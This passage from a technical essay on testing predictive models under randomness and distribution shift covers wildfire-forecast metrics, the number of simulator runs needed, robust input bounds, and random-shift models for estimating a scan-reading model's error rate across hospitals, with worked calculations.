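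They then tested each network on fires from every level. A network trained at level 10 has learned the wrong probabilities for level 20, so a measure of fidelity to the process should give the best results when the two levels match. The calibration error showed this pattern clearly and the squared error partly. Precision and recall did not show it, nor did AUC-PR, the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises both across all thresholds. Kumar and colleagues found the same in simulators of disease spread and of investors who copy their neighbours.

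The measures also differed as the forecasts reached further ahead. On fires at level 20, AUC-PR worsened similarly for networks trained at level 10 and level 20. The squared error worsened for both, but more steeply for the one trained at level 10. The calibration error stayed low and stable for the network trained at level 20.

In another test, they took a network trained at level 20 and compared its forecasts with 1,000 fires from the same start. Precision, recall and AUC-PR fluctuated much more than the squared error and the calibration error when the fires varied more in size. A precision score from one fire can therefore depend heavily on which of the possible fires happened.

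### What calibration error misses

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a low calibration error is necessary but not sufficient for fidelity to the process. If half of the cells burn with a probability of 10% and the other half with a probability of 50%, a forecast of 30% for every cell is perfectly calibrated, even though it is the same for both halves. The squared error does differ, averaging 0.21 for this forecast and 0.17 for the correct probabilities.

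Their claim that calibration error alone can test whether a model has learned the process is therefore too strong. The squared error is a strictly proper score, meaning that only the true probabilities give the best expected result. Its values cannot be compared between levels of randomness, because the expected squared error includes the term $p(1-p)$, which changes with the level. When several networks forecast the same fires, however, this term is the same for all of them, so the network with the lowest expected squared error is closest to the true probabilities. In the study's comparison of four network designs, the squared error, AUC-PR and recall were markedly worse for the weaker designs, while the calibration error was only slightly higher.

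Measuring calibration error also requires many separate fires, because neighbouring cells tend to burn together. Suppose a valley of 1,000 cells burns completely in 30% of runs and not at all in the others. The correct forecast is 0.3 for every cell, but the calibration error after one run is 0.7 if the valley burns and 0.3 if it doesn't, which averages 0.42. The error approaches zero only over many runs. Ten test grids were enough in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, but a process with stronger dependence between cells would require more.

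In the valley example, the map of probabilities also doesn't describe the whole process. If every cell burned independently with a probability of 30%, the map would be the same, but about 300 cells would burn every time. A fire service would prepare differently for the two cases. Lüthen and colleagues describe a similar problem with fast approximations of simulators. Most reproduce the distribution of results at each setting but not the dependence between settings. Even the mean and covariance fully determine a process only in special cases, such as Gaussian processes. A tester who cares about the total burnt area should therefore generate whole fires with the model and compare the distribution of their sizes with that of observed fires.

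### Real wildfires

Kumar and colleagues also used Next Day Wildfire Spread, a dataset of 18,545 wildfire events in the United States. A model receives one day's fire map and 11 variables, such as wind and vegetation, and forecasts the next day's map. Kumar and colleagues re-evaluated a network that the dataset's creators had built, grouping the test fires by how much the burning areas on the two days overlapped. The table shows some of the groups.

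| Overlap (1 = identical) | Fires | Calibration error | Squared error | Precision | Recall | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–0.9 | 4 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.445 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 75 | 0.019 | 0.013 | 57.1% | 70.0% | 0.624 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 142 | 0.022 | 0.019 | 32.4% | 38.1% | 0.283 |
| 0.0–0.1 | 836 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0.044 |
| All test fires | 1,689 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 34.6% | 31.1% | 0.247 |

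For fires that changed almost completely overnight, precision and recall were very low, but so was the calibration error. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to calibration error measuring how well the network models the random process. A simpler possible explanation is that abrupt changes are common in small fires, where nearly all cells are empty and easy to forecast. If 0.7% of cells burn, a forecast of no fire anywhere has a calibration error of only 0.007. In the group of four fires, the network predicted none of the burning cells, yet its calibration error was 0.006. Nobody can rerun a real wildfire to find the true probabilities, so these data cannot show which explanation is right. Reporting calibration separately for cells near the existing fire would make the measure more informative.

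Of five networks, U-Net had the best AUC-PR (0.330) and squared error (0.0096), and AR-NCA had the lowest calibration error (0.0012, compared with 0.0023 for U-Net). Kumar and colleagues recommend first rejecting models with a high calibration error, then comparing how well the rest match the observed outcomes. Both calibration errors are small, so U-Net seems the better choice by that rule.

### Choosing the number of simulator runs

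Estimating probabilities with a simulator requires running each combination of settings repeatedly. In *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) chose five runs per combination. One of their examples is Schelling's model of segregation, in which simulated residents move to a random empty cell when too many of their neighbours belong to other groups. A run converges if everyone stops moving; otherwise, the program ends it after 1,000 steps. Saves and colleagues tested 200 combinations of settings, such as population density and intolerance. Each run took between 3 seconds and 30 minutes, and all 1,000 took about a day and a half.

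Saves and colleagues chose five runs because of their computing budget and then checked whether five were enough. One output was sparsity, which is high when residents have few neighbours from their own group. Its standard deviation between runs of the same setting averaged about 22.5% of the mean. Averaging five runs divides this by $\sqrt{5}$, which gives a relative standard error of about 10%. They report about 4%, which does not fit their own formula. Reaching 4% would take about 32 runs. Five runs may still be enough to show roughly how the settings affect the average, but the evidence for calling that average "highly reliable" is weak.

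A tester can also calculate the number of runs in advance from the smallest difference worth detecting. Saves and colleagues mention a strict standard for simulations, with a 1% risk of a false alarm and a 95% chance of detecting a real difference. By that standard, detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two settings takes about 36 runs of each. This calculation assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere, which was not true in their simulator. A tester can use fewer runs by starting with a few per setting and adding more where the results are still too uncertain.

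Averages can hide the settings that most need more runs. In 16 of the 200 settings, some of the five runs converged and others did not. The variance in whether a run converged, averaged over all settings, was only about 2%, because the other 184 settings gave the same result in all five runs. But if a setting converges half the time, five runs estimate that probability with a standard error of 22 percentage points. Some of the 184 may also be less consistent than they seem. An outcome with a probability of 10% fails to appear in five runs 59% of the time, so stopping whenever all five runs agree would often be too early.

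An average can also describe an outcome that never happens. In the valley that burns completely or not at all, the average burnt area is 300 cells. Suppose the fire service evacuates a village if there is more than a 10% chance of losing 500 cells. The village looks safe based on the average, but more than 500 cells burn in 30% of the runs. To find out whether averaging discards something important, the tester can check whether the decision changes when it is based on all the runs instead of their average.

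Saves and colleagues looked for unstable settings by training one model to predict the simulator's output and another to predict the size of the first model's errors. These errors can come from the first model's own mistakes as well as from the simulator's randomness, so the spread of results from repeated runs at the same setting is more direct evidence of randomness.

### Bounding the effect of wrong inputs

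More runs give a more precise estimate of what the simulator does, but its input distributions or its mechanism may be wrong. For example, it may draw wind speeds that are too low, or spread fire only between neighbouring cells when real fires throw embers across rivers. The same errors affect randomised simulators that developers use to train models.

Ghosh and Lam (2015), in *Robust Analysis in Stochastic Simulation*, show how to bound the effect of wrong inputs. Let $h(X)$ be the simulator's result for random inputs $X$, and let $P$ be their distribution. The average result is $Z(P)=E_P[h(X)]$. As with an unknown perturbation distribution, the tester describes a set $\mathcal U$ of distributions that fit what is known, and calculates

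$$\min_{P\in\mathcal U} Z(P) \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal U} Z(P).$$

If $\mathcal U$ contains the true distribution, the true average lies between these two values. If the tester builds $\mathcal U$ from data so that it contains the true distribution with 95% confidence, the interval between them contains the true average with at least 95% confidence.

Suppose a fire crosses a river when the wind reaches 48 km/h, and experts know only that wind speeds range from 0 to 60 km/h with a mean of 24. The chance of crossing could then be anywhere from zero, if the wind is always 24 km/h, to 50%, if it is 48 km/h half the time and 0 otherwise. If the experts also knew that the standard deviation was 13 km/h, the upper limit would fall to about 23%. Modellers often turn a known range and mean into a triangular distribution, which here gives a 5% chance of crossing, but that figure comes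 mostly from the choice of a triangle.

This example can be solved by hand, but a simulator that draws a new wind speed every hour usually cannot. Ghosh and Lam's method replaces each continuous distribution with adjustable probabilities on a set of randomly chosen values. It runs the simulator to estimate how the result would change if each value became slightly more probable, shifts the probabilities in whichever direction allowed by $\mathcal U$ worsens the result most, and repeats. The search can stop at a local worst case, which would make the interval too narrow, so they recommend starting from several points. They also advise against replacing distributions this way for inputs with many dependent dimensions.

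None of this protects against a wrong mechanism, because the calculation assumes $h$ is correct. If the simulator doesn't model embers, the true chance of crossing the river may lie outside the interval even when the set of wind distributions is correct.

### Learning the gap between simulation and observation

If real observations are available, a model can learn how they differ from simulated ones. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore, 2025) applies this to simulation-based inference, which uses a simulator to infer the parameters that produced the data. In one example, the data describe an epidemic and the parameters are its infection and recovery rates. The standard method trains a network on simulated epidemics to output a probability distribution over the two rates. When real data differ from the simulations, this distribution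 can be far too narrow.

Their method, robust variational neural posterior estimation (RVNP), adds an explicit error model. In one version,

$$x_{\text{obs}} \sim N\big(x,\;\Sigma(\theta)\big),$$

where $x$ is the simulated data, $x_{\text{obs}}$ the observed data, $\theta$ the parameters and $\Sigma(\theta)$ a covariance matrix that a network learns. The method has three main stages:

1. Train one network to imitate the simulator and another to infer the parameters from simulated data.
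2. Fit the error model and the second network together on observations whose true parameters are unknown.
3. Fix the error model, add its errors to simulated data, and train the second network further on the result.

O'Callaghan and colleagues tested this with 100,000 simulations and 10,000 observations per task. They generated the observations themselves so that they would know the right answers, and they built in a mismatch. In the epidemic data, weekend reports missed 5% of infections, which appeared on Monday instead. The table shows the average coverage error. Zero means that the stated uncertainty was right on average, and negative values mean overconfidence.

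| Task and mismatch | Standard method | Fixed error model | Learned error model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour growth: cells missing from tumour cores | −0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Epidemic: late weekend reports | −0.45 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Pendulum: 20% noise instead of 5% | −0.45 | −0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stars: a population unlike the training one | −0.29 | −0.49 | 0.01 |

The learned error model avoided severe overconfidence in all four tasks, while the fixed one worked only when its assumed errors resembled the real mismatch. For the epidemic, learning the errors reduced the typical error in the estimated rates from 0.67 to 0.44 in standardised units. But for the pendulum, the standard method's estimates were slightly more accurate (an error of 0.06 compared with 0.09), and RVNP's uncertainty estimates were too large.

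In the star task, the simulator's mechanism was correct but the distribution of its parameters was wrong. RVNP still gave well-calibrated answers, although its error model describes a disturbance of the data rather than a different population of stars. Good calibration therefore does not prove that the error model describes the real cause of the mismatch.

The method was stable with more than 100 observations but gave poor coverage with very few. The result also depends on the form of the error model. The version above can make the simulated data more variable but cannot shift their average, so it would suit random reporting errors better than a constant shortfall. O'Callaghan and colleagues suggest adding such shifts where they are plausible. But if every report missed a fifth of infections, a shift in the data and a change in the infection rate might explain the counts equally well. Choosing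 between them would require outside evidence, such as a survey of unreported infections.

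## Testing across data sources that differ at random

Suppose the company tests its scan-reading model on 10,000 new patients from the first hospital, and the model gives a wrong answer for 10% of them. The usual standard error is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/10{,}000} = 0.003$, so the model's error rate at this hospital is very probably between 9.4% and 10.6%. At the next hospital, the error rate may still be 8% or 13%, because all 10,000 patients passed through the same machines and referral system, and the test therefore includes only one example of a hospital's conditions.

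### The random distribution shift model

In *Calibrated Inference*, Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025) offer a way to include such differences in the standard error. Their method is meant for what they call dense shifts, which have many small causes, such as the severity of a flu season, local demographics and other features of a place or year. Nobody can measure all of these causes, but their combined effect may behave like random variation. A sparse shift changes only one part of the data-generating process.

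Applied to the scans, their model produces one hospital's data in three steps:

1. Take the distribution for a wider population, say all chest scans in the country, and divide it into $m$ small pieces of equal probability. Each piece holds cases that are alike in the scan, the patient's true condition and the model's answer.
2. Give each piece $k$ an independent random weight $W_k$, which is always positive, and multiply the piece's probability by $W_k/\bar W$, where $\bar W$ is the average weight.
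3. Draw $n$ patients independently from the reweighted distribution.

With 1,000 pieces, for example, a piece whose weight is 1.3 times the average makes up 0.13% of the hospital's cases instead of 0.1%.

The effect on the error rate follows from a short calculation. Count each wrong answer as 1 and each right answer as 0, and let $\theta$ and $\sigma^2$ be the mean and variance of this count in the wider population. If $\mu_k$ is the error rate within piece $k$, the hospital's true error rate $\theta_h$ differs from $\theta$ by

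$$\theta_h - \theta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big(\frac{W_k}{\bar W}-1\Big)(\mu_k-\theta).$$

With many pieces, $\bar W$ is close to the expected weight $E[W]$. The terms of the sum are then almost independent, so their variances add up:

$$Var(\theta_h) \approx \frac{1}{m^2}\,\frac{Var(W)}{E[W]^2}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(\mu_k-\theta)^2 \approx \sigma^2\delta^2, \qquad \delta^2 = \frac{Var(W)}{m\,E[W]^2}.$$

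The second approximation relies on the pieces being small. If the cases in a piece nearly all have the same result, the spread between pieces is as large as the spread between individual cases. Drawing $n$ patients from the hospital adds the ordinary sampling variance of about $\sigma^2/n$, so the variance of the measured error rate $\hat\theta$ around the population's rate is

$$Var(\hat\theta) \approx \sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{n}+\delta^2\Big).$$

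Here $\delta^2$ measures the strength of the shift. A value of 0.001 could come from 1,000 pieces whose weights have a standard deviation equal to their mean, or from 40 pieces whose weights have a standard deviation equal to 20% of their mean. Jeong and Rothenhäusler use $\delta^2$ for the factor by which the shift multiplies the ordinary variance, which is $1+n\delta^2$ in the notation here.

Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, explain why the usual calculation misses the extra term. The shift moves the results of all patients at one hospital together, so it barely affects the spread among them, which is still a good estimate of $\sigma^2$. In their simulation of 1,000 observations with a variance factor of 4, the usual formula gave about a quarter of the true variance.

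### What the shift does to a large test

For an error rate of 10%, $\sigma^2$ is 0.09. If $\delta^2$ is 0.001, the standard error for the 10,000 patients is $\sqrt{0.09 \times 0.0011}$, or about 0.010, more than three times the usual figure. Adding more patients from the same hospital cannot reduce the standard error below $\sqrt{0.09 \times 0.001}$, or about 0.0095.

| Test data | Usual standard error | Standard error with $\delta^2 = 0.001$ |
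|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients from one hospital | 0.0095 | 0.0134 |
| 10,000 patients from one hospital | 0.0030 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000,000 patients from one hospital | 0.0003 | 0.0095 |
| 1,000 patients from each of ten hospitals | 0.0030 | 0.0042 |

The last row assumes that the ten hospitals shift independently, so averaging them divides $\delta^2$ by ten. A single hospital can never provide more information about the country than $1/\delta^2 = 1{,}000$ patients drawn at random from the whole country.

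These figures describe the error rate in the wider population. A prediction for one other hospital is less certain, because that hospital has its own shift. If the two shifts are independent and equally strong, the standard error for the second hospital's true error rate is $\sqrt{0.09\,(0.0001+0.002)}$, or 0.014, and the 95% interval runs from about 7.3% to 12.7%.

The shift is much larger in small groups of patients. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2025) shows that the variance caused by the shift within a group is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population. For a group that makes up 2% of patients and has an error rate of 10%, the lower limit on the standard error rises from 0.0095 to $0.3\sqrt{0.001/0.02}$, or 0.067. A 10% error rate for such a group at one hospital is therefore compatible with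 a rate of more than 20% at another.

### Estimating the strength of the shift

The tester cannot estimate $\delta^2$ from a single hospital's error rate and needs outside information, most directly the error rates at several hospitals. Suppose the company tests the model on 10,000 patients at each of five hospitals and finds error rates of 8.7%, 9.6%, 10.0%, 10.4% and 11.3%. Their variance is 0.0000925. Dividing this by $\sigma^2 = 0.09$ gives 0.00103, and subtracting $1/n = 0.0001$ leaves an estimate of about 0.0009 for $\delta^2$.

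This works only if the hospitals shift independently. If all five belong to one chain that buys the same scanners, they share part of their shift. The shared part cancels when the tester compares them, so the estimate is too low for hospitals outside the chain.

Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann describe a method that needs only one hospital, provided the tester knows some facts about the wider population, such as the average age. The random model implies that the shift affects every measurable quantity equally strongly, relative to that quantity's standard deviation. The shift in age can therefore stand in for the unknown shift in the error rate. For each of $L$ traits, the tester divides the difference between the hospital's average and the population's by the standard deviation, squares the result and averages over the traits:

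$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{(\bar X_\ell-\mu_\ell)^2}{s_\ell^2} \approx \frac{1}{n}+\delta^2.$$

If the hospital's patients are on average one year younger than the country's and ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, the standardised difference is −0.05. Suppose the standardised differences for four other traits are 0.02, 0.03, 0.01 and −0.04. The average of the five squared differences is 0.0011, and subtracting 0.0001 gives $\delta^2 = 0.001$.

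With only five traits, this estimate is very rough. If the traits are uncorrelated and the model is correct, the 95% confidence interval for $\delta^2$ runs from 0.0003 to 0.0065, and the standard error of the error rate could be between 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. Using more traits helps, but correlated traits, such as height and weight, add less information than the same number of uncorrelated ones unless the tester first transforms them to remove the correlation.

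When no population figures are available, an analyst may still have several ways to estimate the same quantity from one dataset. The effect of a drug, for instance, can be estimated after adjusting for different sets of patient characteristics. If the estimates differ by more than sampling error can explain, Jeong and Rothenhäusler attribute the excess to the shift. From $K$ uncorrelated estimates with a weighted mean $\hat\theta_W$ and a weighted variance $\hat\sigma^2_{bet}$ around it, they calculate the interval

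$$\hat\theta_W \pm t_{K-1}\,\frac{\hat\sigma_{bet}}{\sqrt{K-1}},$$

where $t_{K-1}$ is the usual multiplier from the $t$-distribution. At 95% confidence, the multiplier is 2.6 for six estimates and 12.7 for two. The method assumes that all the estimates would agree if the data were unlimited and came from the target population. If they would not, the interval is generally too wide, which is the safer error. Estimates that use nearly the same information make it unstable, and their agreement proves little anyway.

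### Checking whether the shift looks random

A tester can check the strong claim that one number describes the shift in every quantity. If it holds, the standardised differences of many traits should follow a normal distribution with the same spread. The points on a QQ plot, which compares the sorted differences with those expected from a standard normal distribution, should then lie on a straight line. The line has a slope of 1 when there is no shift, and a random shift makes it steeper.

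Jeong and Rothenhäusler found such lines in two datasets. In the first, they compared 180 averages between two replications of a psychology study. In the second, which contained gene activity in human tissues, they compared liver with the remaining tissues, using the product of the two genes' activity levels for each of 1,000 random gene pairs. The shift multiplied the ordinary variance by about 1.5 in the replications and 4.9 in the liver data. When they simulated random shifts of these sizes, the plots looked very similar to the real ones.

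Liver tissue differs from other tissues in a way that resembles chance, which is surprising and is the best evidence that the model applies outside carefully repeated studies. But the replication plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 180 averages include versions with the sign reversed, which makes the distribution more symmetrical. A straight line also shows only that the chosen quantities behave as the model predicts, and the error rate of a scan-reading model may behave differently.

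The plot is most useful for finding exceptions. Suppose 29 of a hospital's 30 traits differ from the national averages by amounts that fit a standard deviation of 0.033, but the other trait, the share of scans from portable machines, differs by 0.6. That point lies far off the line, and the tester should examine the portable machines separately instead of including them in $\delta^2$.

### Evidence from 680 replications

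The largest test of these ideas is in *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024), which used data from two social science projects where many laboratories repeated the same experiments. In the Pipeline project, 25 laboratories tested hypotheses about moral judgement on 29 populations. In Many Labs 1, 36 sites repeated classic and recent findings, such as the effect of describing a choice in terms of gains or losses. Together, the projects supplied 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites.

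Jin and colleagues took every pair of sites that had tested the same hypothesis and tried to predict the second site's result from the first site's data. They used all the data from the first site but only the participants' characteristics, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology, from the second. They calculated 95% prediction intervals by several methods and counted how often the intervals contained the second site's actual result.

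Intervals that ignored differences between sites contained the result too rarely. The standard adjustment assumes covariate shift, in which the mix of participants changes but people with the same recorded characteristics respond the same way everywhere. An analyst can then reweight the first site's participants to resemble the second's. Jin and colleagues tried two such methods, and the intervals from both also contained the result less than 95% of the time. The methods sometimes did worse than no adjustment because they underestimated the remaining uncertainty, and their estimates were not reliably closer to the target. Most of the difference between sites came from people with the same characteristics responding differently, which Jin and colleagues call conditional shift.

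The observed characteristics were nevertheless useful for predicting how large the conditional shift would be. Jin and colleagues measured the shift in characteristics as

$$t_X = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{(\bar X_\ell^{\,Q}-\bar X_\ell^{\,P})^2}{s_\ell^2}},$$

where $P$ is the first site and $Q$ the second, and they divided the conditional shift by its own standard deviation in the same way. On this scale, the conditional shift was usually smaller than $t_X$, and the two tended to rise together. Pairs with one American and one foreign site, for example, tended to show larger shifts of both kinds than pairs within the United States. Without the standardisation, the pattern disappeared or became too unstable to use.

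They therefore built intervals by assuming that the conditional shift is at most $t_X$. These intervals contained the result about 95% of the time for most hypotheses. Intervals based on the worst possible shift did too, but were much wider. When data from other hypotheses at the same sites were available, using them to estimate the ratio of the two shifts gave coverage close to 95% with fairly short intervals.

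The company could apply this to a hospital that has sent patient characteristics but no diagnoses. Suppose $t_X$ is 0.05, the reweighted error rate is 10%, and the standard deviation of errors among similar patients is about 0.3. The basic interval is then $10\% \pm 0.05 \times 0.3$, or 8.5% to 11.5%.

This interval is probably too narrow for an error rate. Most of the replications randomly assigned participants to a treatment with a fixed probability, so part of the variation in their results could not shift. A model's error rate on scans has no such fixed part. Under Jin and colleagues' formulas, the ratio of the two shifts is then roughly standard normal if there are many traits, so it lies between −1 and 1 only about 68% of the time. A 95% interval needs a multiplier of about 2, which gives 7% to 13%.

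The replications are also an unusually favourable case. The laboratories followed the same protocol as closely as they could, and the Pipeline project invited laboratories whose participants were expected to show the original effect. Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings like this. They say the random model may not be appropriate if one study recruits students and another recruits only middle-aged people.

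### Combining sources and choosing new ones

The later paper by Jeong and Rothenhäusler lets the random weights of different sources be correlated, since some sources resemble one another more than others. If two hospitals tend to have too many cases from the same pieces, their shifts are positively correlated, and the second hospital adds less information. The paper approximates a target by a weighted mixture of sources. It chooses the mixture weights to bring the mixture's averages as close as possible to the target's on quantities available in all the sources and the target.

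For gene activity in the brain's cortex, the method gave a weight of 0.78 to the frontal cortex, 0.17 to the cerebellum, 0.05 to one kind of fat tissue, and almost zero to another. A biologist would expect this pattern, although the method used no information about anatomy.

The paper also tested the method on predicting people's incomes in other American states from census data for California and Puerto Rico. The method weighted the two sources by comparing how common about 500 occupations were in each place. When Texas was the target, adding data from Puerto Rico at first reduced every method's error. As Puerto Rico came to dominate the training data, the error rose again for equal weighting and for a standard method that weights each person separately, but it stayed low for the new method. For Washington State, data from Puerto Rico only did harm, and the new method gave them a weight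 close to zero.

A hospital's data also change over time, so the tester has to decide how much to rely on old results. Recent data resemble the future more closely, but there are fewer of them. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) models the changes by letting the weight of each piece vary from one period to the next as a random time series.

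Suppose each month adds an independent shift with $\delta^2 = 0.0005$, and the company has 200 test results from last month and 5,000 from the month before. Last month's result forecasts next month's error rate with a relative variance of $1/200 + 0.0005 = 0.0055$. The older result is two shifts away from next month, but its relative variance is only $1/5{,}000 + 0.001 = 0.0012$, so it is the better forecast. The best weighted average of the two gives last month's result a weight of 12% and has a relative variance of 0.0011.

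Jeong and colleagues show that common weighting rules are special cases of this trade-off. Pooling all data is best when sampling error dominates. When the shift dominates, the best rule either gives most weight to the latest period or lets the weights decay exponentially with age, depending on how the shifts are correlated over time. The method applies only to the variation that remains after the analyst has removed trends and seasonal patterns, because these are predictable.

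Their results are encouraging but modest. In one experiment, they adjusted models that classify yearbook portraits by gender, using portraits from before 1970 for training and later ones for testing. Average accuracy rose by 0.2 to 5.6 percentage points for 10 of the 11 training methods and fell by 0.2 points for the other. Only the adjusted models had an extra round of training, so some of the gain may come from that and not from the weights. In forecasts of stock market volatility, the method was better than pooling or using only the last ten weeks, but no better than ordinary exponential weighting.

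Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Data quality or data quantity?*, address the decision of which data to collect next. Their data usefulness coefficient is the proportion by which a new source would reduce a trained model's excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best model of the same kind. It can be estimated from summaries of the sources' characteristics, without any outcomes. For a target with $n_1$ labelled cases and another source with $n_2$, their definition simplifies to

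$$\frac{1/n_1}{1/n_1+1/n_2+\delta_{12}^2},$$

where $\delta_{12}^2$ is the strength of the shift between the two. Suppose a new hospital has 200 labelled scans of its own, the first hospital offers 10,000, and $\delta_{12}^2$ is 0.002. The coefficient is 0.70, so adding the first hospital's scans should remove 70% of the excess error. A million scans from the first hospital would raise this only to 71%. If the new hospital had 5,000 labelled scans of its own, the first hospital's 10,000 would remove only 9%.

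### Judging a model by a quantile across sources

All these calculations depend on the shift affecting every quantity equally. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, avoid this assumption. They treat each source as an independent draw from a population of sources, without specifying how the sources differ. A model $f$ has a risk $R_e(f)$ at source $e$, which is its average loss there. The risk varies from source to source, and they judge the model by a quantile of its distribution:

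$$q_\alpha(f) = \min\big\{r : P\big(R_e(f)\le r\big)\ge\alpha\big\}.$$

If the loss is the error rate and $\alpha$ is 0.9, this is the lowest error rate that at least 90% of hospitals do not exceed. As with robustness to most perturbations, we can choose $\alpha$ to compromise between the average and the worst case.

To train a model for this goal, they repeatedly calculate its risk at each training source, fit a smooth probability distribution to these risks, and adjust the model to lower the chosen quantile of that distribution. They prove that, under certain conditions, the model comes to rely only on causal relationships as $\alpha$ approaches 1. They also report better results than existing methods on datasets from two standard collections, WILDS and DomainBed. With few training sources, however, a high quantile depends mostly on the shape of the fitted distribution, because there are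 hardly any observed risks near that quantile.

For testing, the number of sources needed follows from a simple calculation. Each independently drawn hospital has a 90% chance of lying at or below the 90th percentile. The chance that all $n$ of them do so without any reaching beyond it is $0.9^n$, which first drops below 5% at

$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047.$$

The largest error rate among 29 hospitals is therefore an upper bound on the 90th percentile with 95% confidence. The same bound for the 99th percentile requires 299 hospitals. The earlier rule for tests without failures gives these numbers, with hospitals in place of perturbations.

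Most companies have far fewer sources. With five hospitals, the largest observed error rate is an upper bound on the 90th percentile with only 41% confidence, because $0.9^5$ is 0.59. At 95% confidence, it bounds only the 55th percentile, and so covers little more than half of all hospitals, because $0.55^5$ is about 0.05.

To conclude more from five hospitals, the tester has to assume a shape for the distribution of error rates. The random shift model implies that they are approximately normal across hospitals. The five error rates in the earlier example have a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 0.96 points. For five normal observations, a 95% upper bound on the 90th percentile lies about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 13.3%, compared with a highest observed rate of 11.3%. The bound is high because five hospitals give a poor estimate of the spread. It would be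 wrong if a few hospitals were much worse than the rest.

### Does a population of hospitals exist?

Both approaches assume that the data come from a distribution. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *Five Reasons Against Assuming a Data-Generating Distribution in Machine Learning*, argue that no true distribution exists and that assuming one can mislead. This objection is especially strong for social data. A hospital's patients came for their own reasons and were not drawn from an infinite population of possible patients. Describing them as a random sample can hide decisions about whom to include and what to measure. The same doubt applies to treating hospitals as a random sample, because history, funding and politics determined which ones exist.

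The best reply uses their own proposal, which is to work with finite populations instead of abstract distributions. Suppose a country has 200 hospitals with suitable scanners, and the company picks 29 of them at random. The randomness comes from this draw, so the company doesn't have to assume anything about how the hospitals came to exist. The chance that the sample misses all 20 of the hospitals with the highest error rates is about 3.7%. The company can therefore be 96% confident that at least 180 of the 200 hospitals have an error rate no higher than the highest in the sample.

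This reply works only if the company chooses the hospitals at random. Hospitals that volunteer tend to be better organised, so 29 volunteers would not support the same conclusion. The random draw also doesn't cover a hospital that opens next year, or the same 200 hospitals after they replace their scanners. For these cases, the tester has to assume that the future will resemble the list in relevant ways. The random shift model can be defended as a description of that kind of change without claiming that a true distribution exists, and a QQ plot may support or contradict the description.

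### When the differences are systematic or targeted

The random model fails when one cause has a large effect in a known direction. Suppose a hospital buys a new detector that raises the learned model's error rate from 10% to 30%. The hospital's patients have the same ages, weights and illnesses as before, so the estimate of $\delta^2$ from patient characteristics stays close to zero, and the calculated interval stays narrow. With $\delta^2 = 0.001$, the 20-point increase is about 21 standard deviations, which is practically impossible under the random model.

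Deliberate changes break the symmetry in a different way. If a company sells its model mainly to hospitals that lack radiologists, those hospitals probably differ from the test hospitals in the same direction, and averaging over more of them does not cancel the difference. Someone who submits altered scans to deceive an insurer concentrates on the cases where the model fails. The weights of the pieces then depend on the errors, but the derivation of $\sigma^2\delta^2$ requires them to be independent.

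Real differences between hospitals probably combine both kinds of shift. The later paper by Jeong and Rothenhäusler suggests hybrid models for such cases but leaves them to future work. Until they exist, the tester can handle the known causes separately. For example, if the country's hospitals use three makes of scanner, the company can report an error rate for each make and use $\delta^2$ only for the differences among hospitals with the same make. With only five hospitals, at least one make will have no more than one hospital, so the company will have to estimate that make's $\delta^2$ from patient characteristics or from the other makes.

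## Checking simulated variation against variation observed in the world

A simulated test predicts how a model will behave on data that nobody has collected yet, so a tester can check the prediction by collecting some of that data. For the scan-reading model, the company can test the model on perturbed copies of each patient's scan and then scan the same patients again. If the simulation is realistic, a model that passes the simulated test for a patient should rarely fail on that patient's second scan.

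The simulation needs to be checked against scans from new patients. The company built the perturbation distribution from fifty pairs of scans, so the simulation will tend to agree with those pairs even if it describes other patients badly. The criterion for passing, like the sizes of the perturbations, should be fixed before anyone looks at the results.

### Size, ranking and individual failures

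The least demanding check compares the size of the simulated and real variation. Suppose the model gives each scan a tumour score between 0 and 1. If the score typically moves by 0.04 under simulated perturbations but by 0.08 between real repeated scans, the simulation is too mild and probably underestimates how often the model fails. Matching sizes would be reassuring, but the model could still fail on different patients in the simulation than in practice.

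A tester choosing between models can compare their rankings under simulated and observed variation. The simulated ranking can be right even when the simulated failure rates are wrong, for example if every model fails twice as often in practice. Researchers usually measure the agreement between the two sets of results with the Pearson correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the results, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

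The strongest evidence that simulated variation matches real variation is that the model fails on the same patients under both. A hospital could then use the simulation to decide which patients to scan twice. It could not do this if the simulation correctly predicted only the model's average performance or how several models rank.

### A check on 100 patients

In a hypothetical example, the company recruits 100 new patients whose tumours the model finds on a first scan. The company makes 1,000 perturbed versions of each scan, and a patient passes if the model still finds the tumour in at least 99% of them. A technician then scans every patient again.

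| | Tumour found on the repeat scan | Tumour missed on the repeat scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the simulation | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Failed the simulation | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Of the 80 patients who passed, 8 had a tumour that the model missed on the repeat scan, so 10% of the passes gave false assurance. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for this share runs from about 4% to 19%. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the misses. If the simulation were accurate, the model would miss at most about 1% of these tumours on a single repeat scan, or fewer than one in 80 patients, and the probability of eight or more misses would be below one in 100,000.

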